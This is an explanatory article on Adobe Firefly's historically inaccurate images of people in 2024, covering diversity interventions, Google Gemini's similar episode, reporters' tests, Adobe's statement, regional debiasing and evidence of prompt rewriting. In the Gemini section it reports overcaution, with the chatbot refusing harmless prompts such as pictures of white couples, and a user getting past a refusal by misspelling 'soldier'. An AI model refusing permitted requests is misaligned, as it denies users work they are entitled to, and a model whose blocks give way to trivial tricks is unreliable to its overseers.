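# Adobe Firefly's historically inaccurate images of 2024

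## Why image generators add diversity, and what went wrong at Google

Adobe Firefly is a family of generative AI models from Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. The first of them generates images from text descriptions, known as prompts. In March 2024, Semafor reported that Firefly had generated images of Black soldiers in Nazi Germany and Black American Founding Fathers, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Weeks earlier, Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any pictures of people because users had posted similar images it had made.

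Adobe launched Firefly as a beta on 21 March 2023 and promoted it mainly on legal grounds. In the launch announcement, Adobe (2023) described the first model as safe for commercial use, saying this was because its training pictures came from Adobe Stock (the company's library of licensed images), openly licensed work and public domain work whose copyright had expired. Adobe (2023) repeated that list in a September release for the commercial version. Using licensed pictures addresses copyright but does nothing by itself about who appears in the pictures. Adobe treated that as a separate task in the launch announcement, promising to keep "countering potential harmful bias" as it introduced further models.

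### How a model acquires its defaults

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. The best-studied example is Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on about 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, scraped from the web. Outsiders can search this training data. During training, software adds random noise to a picture in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

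This procedure never checks a picture against a fact. The network learns statistical links between words and visual features, so if most of the pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men, the prompt "an engineer" will mostly produce men. A model's default is what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a feature such as skin tone or gender. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) treats this copying of patterns in the training data as the expected result, since developers train these models to fit that data.

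Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) did an early audit of Stable Diffusion's default output in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave the model the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, and made 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of actual software developers in the United States were white. These results come from a 2022 model and are now dated, but they show the problem that developers were trying to fix when Firefly appeared.

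Whether such a model copies the skew of its data or exaggerates it is harder to say than the gap between 99 and 56 suggests. That gap compares pictures with the workforce, and as Roos and colleagues point out, a comparison of this kind cannot separate a model that amplified its training data from one that merely reproduced it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the more useful comparison, between Stable Diffusion's pictures and the pictures it learned from. They measured how far each set lay from an even split between men and women, and took the difference:

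amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The training pictures were therefore 25 points away from an even split and the generated pictures 40 points away, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over 62 occupations was 12.57 points.

Much of this came from the captions. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so in 68% of captions for female mechanics, against 30% for male ones. A test prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" mentions no gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that mention none either. Among those, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the model's images. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the gendered captions and kept the ones worded most like the prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points,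 so the model was mostly copying the imbalance in its training data and exaggerating it somewhat.

Part of the remainder may come from a setting called guidance, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At each step the system makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then pushes the result further in the direction in which the two differ:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

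A larger w gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes experiments in which stronger guidance drew a model's output toward a single prototype, though only up to a limit. If the prototype faced left, for instance, a larger share of the pictures faced left as guidance increased. The experiments covered features such as pose and the colour of flowers. Skin tone seems likely to behave the same way, and Roos and colleagues found that sampling settings alone could raise or lower a trained model's bias.

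The skew persisted after the 2022 models. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and an automatic classifier labelled 76.4% of them male. The share it labelled white rose slightly, from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. In a small trial on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did somewhat better, producing 68.5% men compared with 84.5% for the open models.

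### Where a developer can step in

A developer that ships a model with defaults like these will disappoint many of its users and may embarrass itself. Developers therefore use diversity interventions, which are steps added to make pictures of people vary more in race, gender or age than they would by default. Developers can add these steps in four main places.

- In the training data, a developer can add pictures of groups that rarely appear, or change how much weight each picture carries. Removing pictures is riskier. When OpenAI filtered the data for its model DALL-E 2, the filter itself created or amplified demographic biases. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, partly because they had made the model less likely to draw women.
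- By tuning, a developer can train a finished model further on chosen examples until it favours more varied output.
- Prompt rewriting leaves the model alone. Software changes or adds to the user's prompt, unseen by the user, before the image model receives it.
- Output filters work on the finished pictures, which software can inspect and then discard or replace.

Prompt rewriting takes little effort and is quick to change, and it also makes it easiest to see how a well-meant rule goes wrong. Suppose a rule inserts a random race and gender whenever a prompt mentions a person without giving either. When a user types "a portrait of a doctor", the image model receives "a portrait of a South Asian woman, a doctor" one time and "a portrait of a Black man, a doctor" the next. Doctors come from every group, so each picture is plausible, and a set of them is closer to the real profession than twenty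 pictures of white men would be.

Suppose the user then types "a portrait of a Founding Father". This prompt gives no race or gender either, so the rule applies, and the image model receives "a portrait of a South Asian woman, a Founding Father". The result is historically false because the Founding Fathers were particular white men of the eighteenth century, so the phrase determines their race and gender without stating them. The wording of the two prompts doesn't show this difference, so to get both right, the software would need some information about which descriptions refer to people whose appearance is historically established.

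OpenAI set an early precedent in July 2022, when it announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect "the diversity of the world's population". The technique worked at the system level when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender; OpenAI's example was "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

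The announcement did not explain the method, but outsiders soon found evidence of it. A New Scientist report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it produced a picture of a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's software had added a word to the end of each prompt, which the image model drew as the sign's text.

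The technique's effect is less certain than the 12-fold figure implies. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) later collected 50 DALL-E 2 pictures for each occupation through OpenAI's programming interface. For 72% of the occupations, they found no Black people. OpenAI may not have applied the technique to that interface, or its effect may have been weak. They also tested prompts that named a race or gender, as rewritten prompts do. The model usually complied, but at least 9% of the pictures for "black mail carrier" showed white people, and "a female announcer" introduced a new skew, producing mostly East Asian women.

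By 2024, the rewriting was visible in OpenAI's next model, DALL-E 3. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked it for "a group of rich people", and the system expanded the request into a long description that began with "a diverse group". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for just "rich people", the expanded prompt contained nothing about diversity and the pictures showed little. Twenty requests for "a successful person" produced twenty young men who appeared to be white. An intervention that depends on a phrase like "a group of" will miss many of the prompts that need it, and there is no reason to expect it to leave alone the ones that don't. Baum and Villasenor contrast these prompts with requests for street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, where a realistic picture should reflect the people who live in each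 city.

### Gemini in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google renamed its chatbot Bard to Gemini and added image generation. Within three weeks, users of the social network X were posting Gemini's pictures of the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, also mentions colonial figures and popes, and an essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities adds Vikings.

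The most damaging pictures showed German soldiers of the Second World War. According to a New York Times story carried by the Bangkok Post, one user asked for a German soldier in 1943 and Gemini refused. The user then misspelled the word as "Solidier", and Gemini returned several people of colour in German uniform. If that account is right, the misspelling got past some block Google had placed on the request but did not switch off whatever was varying the people shown. The Associated Press said in a story in Newsday (2024) that it could not independently verify which prompts produced the best-known images.

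Users complained just as loudly that Gemini declined to draw white couples, though it drew Chinese and Black couples on request. Screenshots showed the chatbot declining to make pictures of people based on ethnicity or skin tone, citing a need to avoid "harmful stereotypes and biases." Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a competing AI company, took up the complaints and called Gemini racist.

On 22 February Google paused all image generation of people. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, defended variety for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog, but conceded that historical contexts "have more nuance to them". The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this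 tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless prompts.

In an unusually direct admission, Google confirmed that its own diversity intervention, rather than an oddity in the training data, had produced the false pictures. It did not say which part of the system it had changed. "Tuning" may mean further training of the image model, instructions to the chatbot that wrote its prompts, or both. General over-caution also does not explain why Gemini would refuse to draw a white couple but draw a Black one. On this point, Raghavan wrote only that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

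Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (1 March 2024) described errors similar to Google's in Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook. Imagine showed Black popes when asked for a group of popes, and Asian women when asked for "a group of people in American colonial times".

Google took six months to let Gemini generate pictures of people again. On 28 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would return over the following days with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got it first, and only in English. Some free accounts got it in early 2025, according to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

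## What reporters found in March 2024 and how Adobe replied

Nearly three weeks after Google's pause, Alan Haburchak of the news site Semafor noticed that Firefly was making pictures much like the ones that had embarrassed Google. He told his colleague Reed Albergotti, the technology editor, who ran some tests. Albergotti published the results on 13 March in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024).

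Albergotti used prompts similar to those that had led Gemini to produce historically inaccurate images. For "a picture of German soldiers in 1945", Firefly drew Black soldiers serving Nazi Germany. It also put Black men and women into scenes of the Founding Fathers and the 1787 Constitutional Convention, and drew Black Vikings.

Albergotti also tried a prompt unrelated to history. He asked for a comic book character who was an old white man, and Firefly returned four pictures. One showed the man he had asked for, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. This is a different fault from the historical errors, because the prompt stated the character's race and gender, which a prompt about the Founding Fathers leaves open. Image models sometimes miss stated features, as DALL-E 2 did in at least 9% of its pictures of a "black mail carrier". Firefly's three misses in four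 are a far higher rate, although four pictures are a very small sample.

### Repeat tests

The most detailed repeat appeared in *Adobe AI Erases White People, Including America's Founders*, an article by the right-wing American news site The National Pulse. The prompt "America's Founding Fathers" produced a picture of a Black woman and a Black man, and "European People in the Middle Ages" produced eight Black people in medieval dress. The site considered its picture for "German soldiers in 1945" as dubious as Semafor's.

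The site described one picture for each prompt. There may have been others, since Firefly had given Albergotti four for the comic book character, and a writer making this argument had an incentive to choose the worst. The rest of the batch would have been informative in the medieval case, because the picture described showed eight Black people. If Adobe's software was adding variety, it was doing so between pictures rather than within this one.

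The Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, is a weaker source because it may have only retold Semafor's findings. The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, credited the Mail with running its own tests and quoted the results: Black Vikings, Black men and women among the Founding Fathers, and Black soldiers in German uniform. But Albergotti had covered all these subjects, and the Mail's phrase "were inserted into roles" also appears in his article.

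Two outlets with no obvious political stake also tried Firefly. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* included a picture its staff made with the prompt "image of the Founding Fathers and the constitutional convention in 1787". The caption identifies the model as Firefly 2, which Adobe had launched the previous October. In *Google's Gemini Is Not Alone*, the financial news site Benzinga reported "mixed results" from its own testing but gave no prompts or counts. It produced part of that article with an AI writing tool. If "mixed" means that some pictures were accurate, this is the only hint in the press coverage that Firefly sometimes got such prompts right.

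### How much these tests can establish

Albergotti and the National Pulse both got historically inaccurate images from Firefly with short, ordinary prompts. Neither needed a trick like the misspelled word in the Gemini story. Adobe never disputed the images.

How often Firefly made the error is another matter. The reporters chose prompts to provoke it, looked at a handful of pictures and did not say how many times they tried. The missing count makes a large difference. Suppose that one Firefly picture in twenty is wrong for prompts like these, that errors occur independently and that each request returns four pictures. The chance of at least one wrong picture in a single request is then

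1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

A reporter who tried three historical subjects once each would find an error in all three less than 1% of the time, but one who tried each subject ten times would find at least one error per subject about 66% of the time. Without knowing how many requests reporters made, a reader can't tell whether the fault was common or fairly rare and found only through repeated attempts. Other people found the same kind of picture within about two days, which suggests the fault wasn't very rare. But an outlet that got accurate pictures would have had little reason to publish a story.

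The tests reveal even less about the cause, because none of the reports includes the control that matters, a prompt for a group that was historically not white. In February, Frank Fleming, who writes scripted content for the Daily Wire, had asked Gemini for Zulu warriors and Japanese samurai as well as for popes, knights and Vikings. Gemini varied only the European groups. Fleming inferred that its software first checked whether a prompt would normally produce white people, and diversified the result only if it would. Even if he was wrong about the mechanism, his comparison narrowed the possible causes. No outlet reported trying Zulu warriors on Firefly, so its results are equally consistent with an intervention that alters every group and one that alters only some.

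Albergotti attributed the pictures to a technical shortcoming, saying that designers had tried to avoid stereotypes and the models could not detect when history should take precedence. The National Pulse rejected this explanation and blamed deliberate programming, but its evidence for this came from Gemini. The headline claim that Firefly "erases white people" also overstates the test results. Firefly drew a white man and a white woman in the comic book test, and neither Semafor nor the National Pulse described it refusing to draw anyone, which Gemini had done.

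### Adobe's statement

Adobe sent Semafor a statement, which Albergotti added to the article in an update. The statement is the company's main public account of the episode.

Adobe began its reply by saying that Firefly helps people develop creative ideas and "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". The Decoder mentioned a similar defence, that image generators are not history books and may be imaginative.

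Adobe's advertising makes this distinction less clear. In the October 2023 release for Firefly Image 2, Adobe (2023) promised "more photorealistic image quality", down to skin pores, and said that the model would recognise more landmarks and cultural symbols. This is compatible with Adobe's defence, since a photorealistic picture can show an invented scene, but the release did not warn customers against using the model for historical subjects. The defence also does not cover the comic book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical but invented for a creative project, the use Adobe described.

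Adobe also said it trained its models on "diverse datasets" to get commercially safe results that don't perpetuate harmful stereotypes. Adobe thereby conceded that it was trying to influence who appears in Firefly's pictures, but it did not explain how. It did not define "diverse" or give any figures. It mentioned only the training data, which is one of several places where a developer can intervene, and did not say whether software also changed prompts after users typed them. Varied training data also doesn't explain why Firefly would ignore the words "white man" in three pictures out of four.

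Adobe also said that it tested Firefly's output extensively, partly to make sure that pictures "match the reality of the world we live in". Read literally, that standard applies to the present day, so a tester who checks whether pictures of soldiers or politicians resemble today's population could approve a picture that is absurd for 1945 or 1787. The timing also casts doubt on the claim of extensive testing. Gemini's German soldiers and Founding Fathers had been in the news since February, but the same subjects still produced errors in Firefly in mid-March, so Adobe either had not tried them or had tried them and not yet fixed the results.

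Adobe then said that, given the nature of generative AI and the amount of data involved, Firefly "isn't always going to be correct", and it recognised that these pictures were "inadvertently off base". It clearly admitted that the pictures were wrong but denied that anyone had meant them to be. Adobe explained much less than Google, which had blamed its own tuning. Adobe blamed the general unreliability of the technology, but random unreliability would produce all kinds of mistakes about German soldiers, such as the wrong helmets or the wrong decade. Its statement did not explain why the reported errors concerned race and gender.

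Finally, Adobe said that it builds feedback mechanisms into its products so that it can see problems and "fix them through retraining or adjusting filters". It did not promise to correct these particular errors or set a date for doing so, and it did not say what a correct picture would look like. The word "filters" is the only suggestion that something besides the trained model shaped the results, and Adobe did not explain it.

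Within six weeks, on 23 April, Adobe released a new model, Firefly Image 3, in beta. Adobe (2024) advertised better lighting, better rendering of people and crowds, and pictures that "accurately reflect long, complex prompts", but did not mention history or the March pictures. Following prompts more closely might have helped with the comic book character, but it would not by itself help with the Founding Fathers, because that prompt doesn't state their race.

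Complaints continued, but they are poor evidence of whether Adobe fixed the historical errors. In *DEI and Woke crap*, a March 2025 post on Adobe's community forum, a first-time user described repeatedly asking for a country singer, a hard worker and other types of person. The user wrote that Firefly returned two Black men, a white woman and an Asian person each time. Those prompts leave race open, so Adobe may well have wanted varied results.

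### Firefly stayed available

Adobe announced no pause like Google's, and events over the next few weeks indicate that it didn't quietly make one.

A complaint posted on 24 March, eleven days after Semafor's article, is the clearest evidence that Firefly was still accepting prompts about historical figures and drawing people for them. In the forum post *Stop Being so Woke* (2024), a user wrote that the prompt "President George Washington" had returned two pictures of women and two of non-white men. Adobe may have briefly suspended such prompts between 13 and 24 March, though no outlet reported a suspension.

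VentureBeat (2024) reported that Adobe introduced Structure Reference at its annual Summit on 25–28 March. The feature lets users upload a picture to guide the layout of new ones. Adobe added it to Firefly's text-to-image app, the same kind of tool that had produced the disputed pictures. By the April release, people had used Firefly to make more than 7 billion images.

Adobe faced little commercial pressure to stop. It held its quarterly earnings call on 14 March, the day after the Semafor article, and nobody mentions the historical pictures in Refinitiv's transcript, *Q1 2024 Adobe Inc Earnings Call* (2024). Executives said that customers had generated over 6.5 billion assets with Firefly, including designs and text effects as well as images. Shantanu Narayen, the chief executive, expressed pride in the "responsible manner" in which Adobe had adopted generative AI. Of the ten analysts who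 asked questions, several pressed the company on its revenue forecast and one brought up the after-hours fall in its share price.

### Reception in the press and in politics

The story spread quickly for a few days, mostly among conservative outlets. The best list of the coverage is *Adobe Firefly AI Generates Historically Inaccurate and Racially Misleading Images*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It collects 15 articles from 13 to 15 March, eight of them from right-leaning publishers, including the Daily Mail, the New York Post, Breitbart, the Daily Wire and the conspiracy site InfoWars. Several of the others are copies. Yahoo carried Semafor's article, and a site called ExBulletin appears to have put the New York Post's story through a rewording program, which changed "woke footsteps" in the headline to "wakeful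 footsteps". Far fewer people tested Firefly than the number of articles suggests.

Software assigns the monitor's labels, and the OECD states that they don't represent its official views. An "AI incident" involves harm that has already happened, while "complementary information" covers background and responses. The software labelled the whole episode and 11 of the 15 articles as incidents. It labelled three others complementary information because it found no actual harm in them. It gave reasons for and against calling the remaining article, from the technology site Windows Report, an incident, then labelled it one, "but could be borderline".

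All 15 articles concern the same pictures, so the disagreement comes from how reporters told the story and how the software interpreted it. The reasoning behind the main label is also weak. The software listed the harm as pictures that "perpetuate harmful stereotypes", but Albergotti had traced them to an attempt to avoid stereotypes. Elsewhere it cited misinformation and public outcry, but it did not identify anyone the pictures had misled. The entry is useful as a dated list of coverage, but it is not evidence that Firefly harmed people.

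Gemini drew far more attention than Firefly. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the New York Post had put Gemini on its cover, and House Republicans had shared that cover on X with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Albergotti wrote of calls for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign, and Benzinga mentioned a House Judiciary Committee inquiry into whether the White House had influenced Gemini. Adobe faced nothing comparable, which Albergotti explained by saying that it lacks Google's high profile and had not become a political target. Timing probably mattered too, since by mid-March Firefly was the third well-known generator to make these mistakes, after Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

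The subject reached federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section cites "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

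The order doesn't name a company, and nothing in it points to Adobe. Firefly had drawn Black Founding Fathers and Black Vikings, but no report described it drawing a pope. All three subjects had featured in the complaints about Gemini, as had the refusals. Crouse (2025), in *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, took the order to refer to Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

Although its first example is about pictures, the order mainly regulates text. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, one of which requires the models to prioritise historical accuracy. It defines these models by their ability to produce "natural-language responses", which excludes image generators like Firefly. Agencies could still apply the principles to image generators, because the order directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing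 rules, to set out factors for deciding whether to apply them to other kinds of AI model.

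## What Adobe's documents and users reveal about how Firefly chose whom to show

Adobe never explained why the errors concerned race and gender, so outsiders offered their own explanations. Albergotti attributed the errors to the models' failure to tell when historical accuracy should outweigh variety. He called this failure "inherent in the architecture" of generative AI and expected it to lessen as models became better at understanding language.

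As a dissenting view, Albergotti quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thought that Gemini's errors, including a refusal to promote meat, came from an extreme left-wing outlook in Google's company culture. Albergotti pointed out that Adobe is a more traditional company with no comparable history of employee activism, yet its generator made the same kind of picture. That counts against any explanation that depends on Google's culture. Values could still have played a part at Adobe, since a company without activist employees can also decide that its pictures of doctors shouldn't all show white men.

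A third explanation is that both companies added a diversity intervention and neither made an adequate exception for history. This overlaps with Albergotti's view but blames a design decision. A model that only copied its training pictures would mostly draw white German soldiers, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the errors. Something had to push Firefly away from that default, and a company can narrow or remove such an intervention without waiting for a better model.

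### The argument from training data

Albergotti reasoned that Google and Adobe had trained on very different datasets but made the same mistakes, so the technology they shared had to be the cause. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Adobe's dataset was less distinctive than the company had implied, because Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some from its competitors.

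The AI-generated pictures in Firefly's training data came through Adobe Stock, where contributors had uploaded them for sale, and made up about 5% of that data. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* traces that figure to statements on Adobe's Discord server, while Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* attributes it to Adobe's response to the story. The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) quotes Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet from the Bloomberg article as saying that training on such pictures undermined the idea that Firefly was unique among competing services.

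Five per cent of hundreds of millions of pictures is at least ten million, and training on that many could pass on some of another generator's tendencies. But none of these accounts mentions pictures from Google, and Firefly 2 can't have learned the error from Gemini's pictures, because Gemini added image generation only in February 2024, four months after Adobe launched Firefly 2. Albergotti's premise needs a correction, but he was probably right that the two datasets didn't each happen to contain the same fault. His conclusion is weaker, because two companies that made similar interventions would also get similar errors from different data.

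### Adobe's account of its design

Adobe had described such an intervention a year before the Semafor article. According to Popular Science's *Adobe built its Firefly AI art generator to avoid bias*, Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president for generative AI, said at the March 2023 launch that the company had deliberately made Firefly vary the age, gender and ethnicity of the people it draws, so that it wouldn't repeat the skew in its training pictures. Users could still ask for something specific.

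Adobe Design's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* gives more detail. The article is undated, but it was probably written in 2023, because it compares Firefly's current output with what had been available "just a few short months ago". It recommends adding country or cultural details to prompts. For race, developers use regional debiasing, in which they assign values to the distribution of race or skin tone in each region. A prompt that leaves race open, such as "woman", then returns people representative of the user's location.

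The same article gives "prompts returning results with only white people" as an example of the undesirable results Adobe's testers were looking for. That is a sensible warning sign for the prompt "a doctor", but an accurate picture of the 1787 Constitutional Convention would also show only white people. Adobe's teams assessed more than 25,000 prompts and 50,000 images, yet the article discusses no historical prompts. Elsewhere, Adobe Design listed "fair, accurate, and diverse representation" as a single goal, which leaves open what to do when accuracy and diversity conflict.

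*Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, a 2024 slide presentation by Adobe engineering manager Xiaoyang Li, lists two measures against bias in the released product: "increasing variety during prompt inference" and customised strategies for different regions. "Prompt inference" isn't a standard term, but it most likely refers to the moment when Firefly processes a prompt, so the first measure could be prompt rewriting or a change in how the model samples its pictures. Either way, Adobe was intervening after training as well as in the training data. Its statement to Semafor mentioned only the training data as a source of diversity.

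Adobe's instructions for software developers are more explicit. Developers who connect their programs to Firefly can send a language and region code with each request, in a field called "promptBiasingLocaleCode". Adobe's *Firefly API (V3)* says that "the prompt will be biased to generate more relevant content for that region". If the developer leaves the field empty, Firefly detects the region from the user's profile and browser language settings. Adobe's *Terminology* gives American English as the default.

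That field name dates from June 2024, three months after the disputed pictures, but Adobe's *Firefly Image 3 Model (preview)* lists it as a new name for an older field, "locale". Adobe's *Changelog* dates the earlier versions of these tools to late 2023, so some regional setting almost certainly existed in March 2024, although the old name doesn't show how it worked.

### What this design would do to a historical prompt

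Adobe has not published the values it assigns to each region, so any calculation can only be an illustration. Assume that Firefly gives American users a white person 58% of the time, that each picture shows one person and that it draws each of the four pictures independently. The chance that at least one picture shows someone who isn't white is

1 − 0.58⁴ ≈ 0.89

The century doesn't enter into this calculation. If the software treats "a soldier in 1945" as leaving race open, the user will get at least one non-white soldier in 89% of requests, just as with "a soldier". The same assumptions also produce some lopsided results:

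chance of one white person or none = 4 × 0.58 × 0.42³ + 0.42⁴ ≈ 0.20

One request in five would return at most one white person even if Firefly matched the population's racial makeup perfectly over many requests. The users who get those results are most likely to complain.

The National Pulse's picture of eight Black people in medieval Europe is harder to explain this way. If Firefly chose each person's race separately and 13% of the people it drew were Black, about one in 12 million pictures of eight people would show only Black people. If it chose once per picture and applied the result to everyone, 13% of pictures would. Adding a single word such as "Black" to the prompt would apply one choice to everyone in the picture.

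Like "a Founding Father", the prompt "German soldiers in 1945" doesn't state a race, but the context largely implies one. It names a nationality, but Adobe Design didn't say whether that makes a prompt specific. If it doesn't, a tester in the United States would get German soldiers with the racial mix of present-day America, which is roughly what Albergotti described.

The design Adobe documented doesn't explain why Firefly mishandled "old white man" in Albergotti's comic book test, because Costin had said that specific requests would still work. Regional values for skin tone also can't explain why two of the four pictures showed women.

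None of these documents connects the March 2024 pictures to regional debiasing. The link is an inference from how well the method fits the results, but a general rule that varied ethnicity the same way in every country would fit the results of Albergotti's prompts just as well. Distinguishing between these explanations requires reports from users in other countries.

### Reports from users in other countries

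Adobe's community forum has many such reports, but they need careful reading because people post when something has gone wrong and often leave out the exact prompt or the other pictures in the set. Some results also don't repeat. In *DEI and Woke crap*, the user who had complained of getting the same four people every time tried again the next day and found a different pattern, mostly women. That user had also reported that "a terrible person" returned four white men, but another user who tried the prompt got a Black man in army clothes and three zombies.

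The replies also differ in authority, since Adobe employees write some of them but volunteers called Community Experts write many more. The newer version of the forum makes the two groups harder to tell apart by labelling one frequent volunteer a "Community Manager", although the signature under the posts reads "not an Adobe employee", as *P: Regional bias in images* (2024) shows. This volunteer often gives an explanation that may be right but isn't Adobe's own: the company had to choose between making everyone look the same, mixing ethnicities in every picture and matching the user's region.

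The most useful staff reply, from 24 October 2023, appears in *generating incorrect nationalities* (2023), where a user in India had noticed that prompts such as "woman" and "men" always returned Indian people. An Adobe employee answered that Firefly used the location in a user's profile to show people of similar ethnicity, and that naming an ethnicity in the prompt would "override the region default". Regional debiasing was therefore in use almost five months before Semafor's tests. In February 2024, another employee, logged in from Singapore, filed a bug report because Firefly defaulted to local ethnicity and users could not choose a mixed group. The bug was marked unresolved on the forum, and the only reply in *Bias in human images prompt* (2024) came from a volunteer.

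Regional matching also changed much more than skin tone. Several users described the results in *P: Regional bias in images* (2024). On 8 March 2024, five days before the Semafor article, a user in Switzerland wrote that Firefly had dressed stand-up comedians like cowherds and put the Alps outside office windows. Two weeks later, a user in Peru complained that Firefly showed people in traditional or ancient Peruvian dress, whatever the prompt. A user in Japan kept getting clothes from the Edo period, which ended in 1868.

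These pictures would make sense if Firefly's software added a country to the prompt. Pictures with "Swiss" in the caption probably show more folk costume and mountains than everyday life in Switzerland does, and an image model would copy that. A measure meant to reduce stereotypes would then have introduced new ones. The error in Japan is also the reverse of the one in Semafor's test. Firefly dressed modern people in clothes from the past, whereas in Semafor's test it showed soldiers of 1945 who looked as if they came from a modern population.

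Some user reports don't fit the regional explanation. In *Proper UK representation of scenes* (2024), a user with a British internet connection kept getting American scenery, even with "UK" in the prompt. The American default in Adobe's developer instructions might explain this if Firefly failed to detect the user's region, or if the browser was set to American English. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* (2025), a white user in Europe complained that group pictures showed mostly people of colour. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly follows the location of the user or of their VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. The user answered that any VPN connection went through the user's own country. Firefly may have applied a general push for variety as well as a regional one, as Li's two measures suggest.

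### When users named a race

The override that Adobe's employees described often failed. Albergotti found a May 2023 complaint from a customer who had asked Firefly for a comic with an elderly white man as a character and got one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white person. This result is so similar to that of Albergotti's own test that the fault had probably existed for at least ten months when he published. In the regional bias thread, a user in Guatemala got people who looked indigenous whatever race the prompt named, and another user asked for a white man and got an Asian one.

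One possible cause is the word "white", which captions use for many things besides skin. In January 2024, a user reported in the *generating incorrect nationalities* thread that "black" and "brown" worked as descriptions of people, but that no colour word produced a white woman. A volunteer suggested "caucasian", and an Adobe employee recommended the same word in 2025. If Firefly's software didn't recognise "white" as an ethnicity, it would have treated "old white man" as leaving race open. That would explain the Black man in Albergotti's results, but not the women.

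The same thread opens with a complaint that only one of four pictures of Vikings showed a northern European, and that asking for a northern European made almost no difference. This would be a valuable early example of a historical error, but its date is uncertain. The post is dated 24 June 2024 on the older forum and 11 May 2023 in the newer copy of *generating incorrect nationalities*, possibly because Adobe merged several threads and kept the earliest date.

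Prompts with famous names fail for another reason, which is that Firefly removes the names, according to Adobe Design's article on bias. For "Vanna White dancing", a prompt about an American television presenter, it draws "a woman dancing" instead. If Firefly treated "President George Washington" the same way, the image model received little more than "President", which leaves race and gender open. That would explain the two women and two non-white men in *Stop Being so Woke*. Another user in that thread gave a similar explanation, that Adobe doesn't train Firefly on famous faces. In *Images are discriminating against "White" ppl* (2025), a user asked for President Trump and got people of colour, and an Adobe employee confirmed in July 2025 that Firefly doesn't support celebrity names. Name removal can't explain the Founding Fathers or the German soldiers, because those prompts didn't name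 anyone.

### Signs of prompt rewriting

The clearest evidence of prompt rewriting appeared in September 2025. In *Why would it add things about race?* (2025), a user asked Firefly for a sign telling employees to wash their hands before returning to work. The signs included the words "Asian", "latinx" and "Light skinned". A volunteer tried the prompt with Firefly Image 4 and got signs that mentioned light and dark skin tones. The volunteer guessed that Firefly was adding diversity terms to the prompt and then wrongly treating them as text for the sign.

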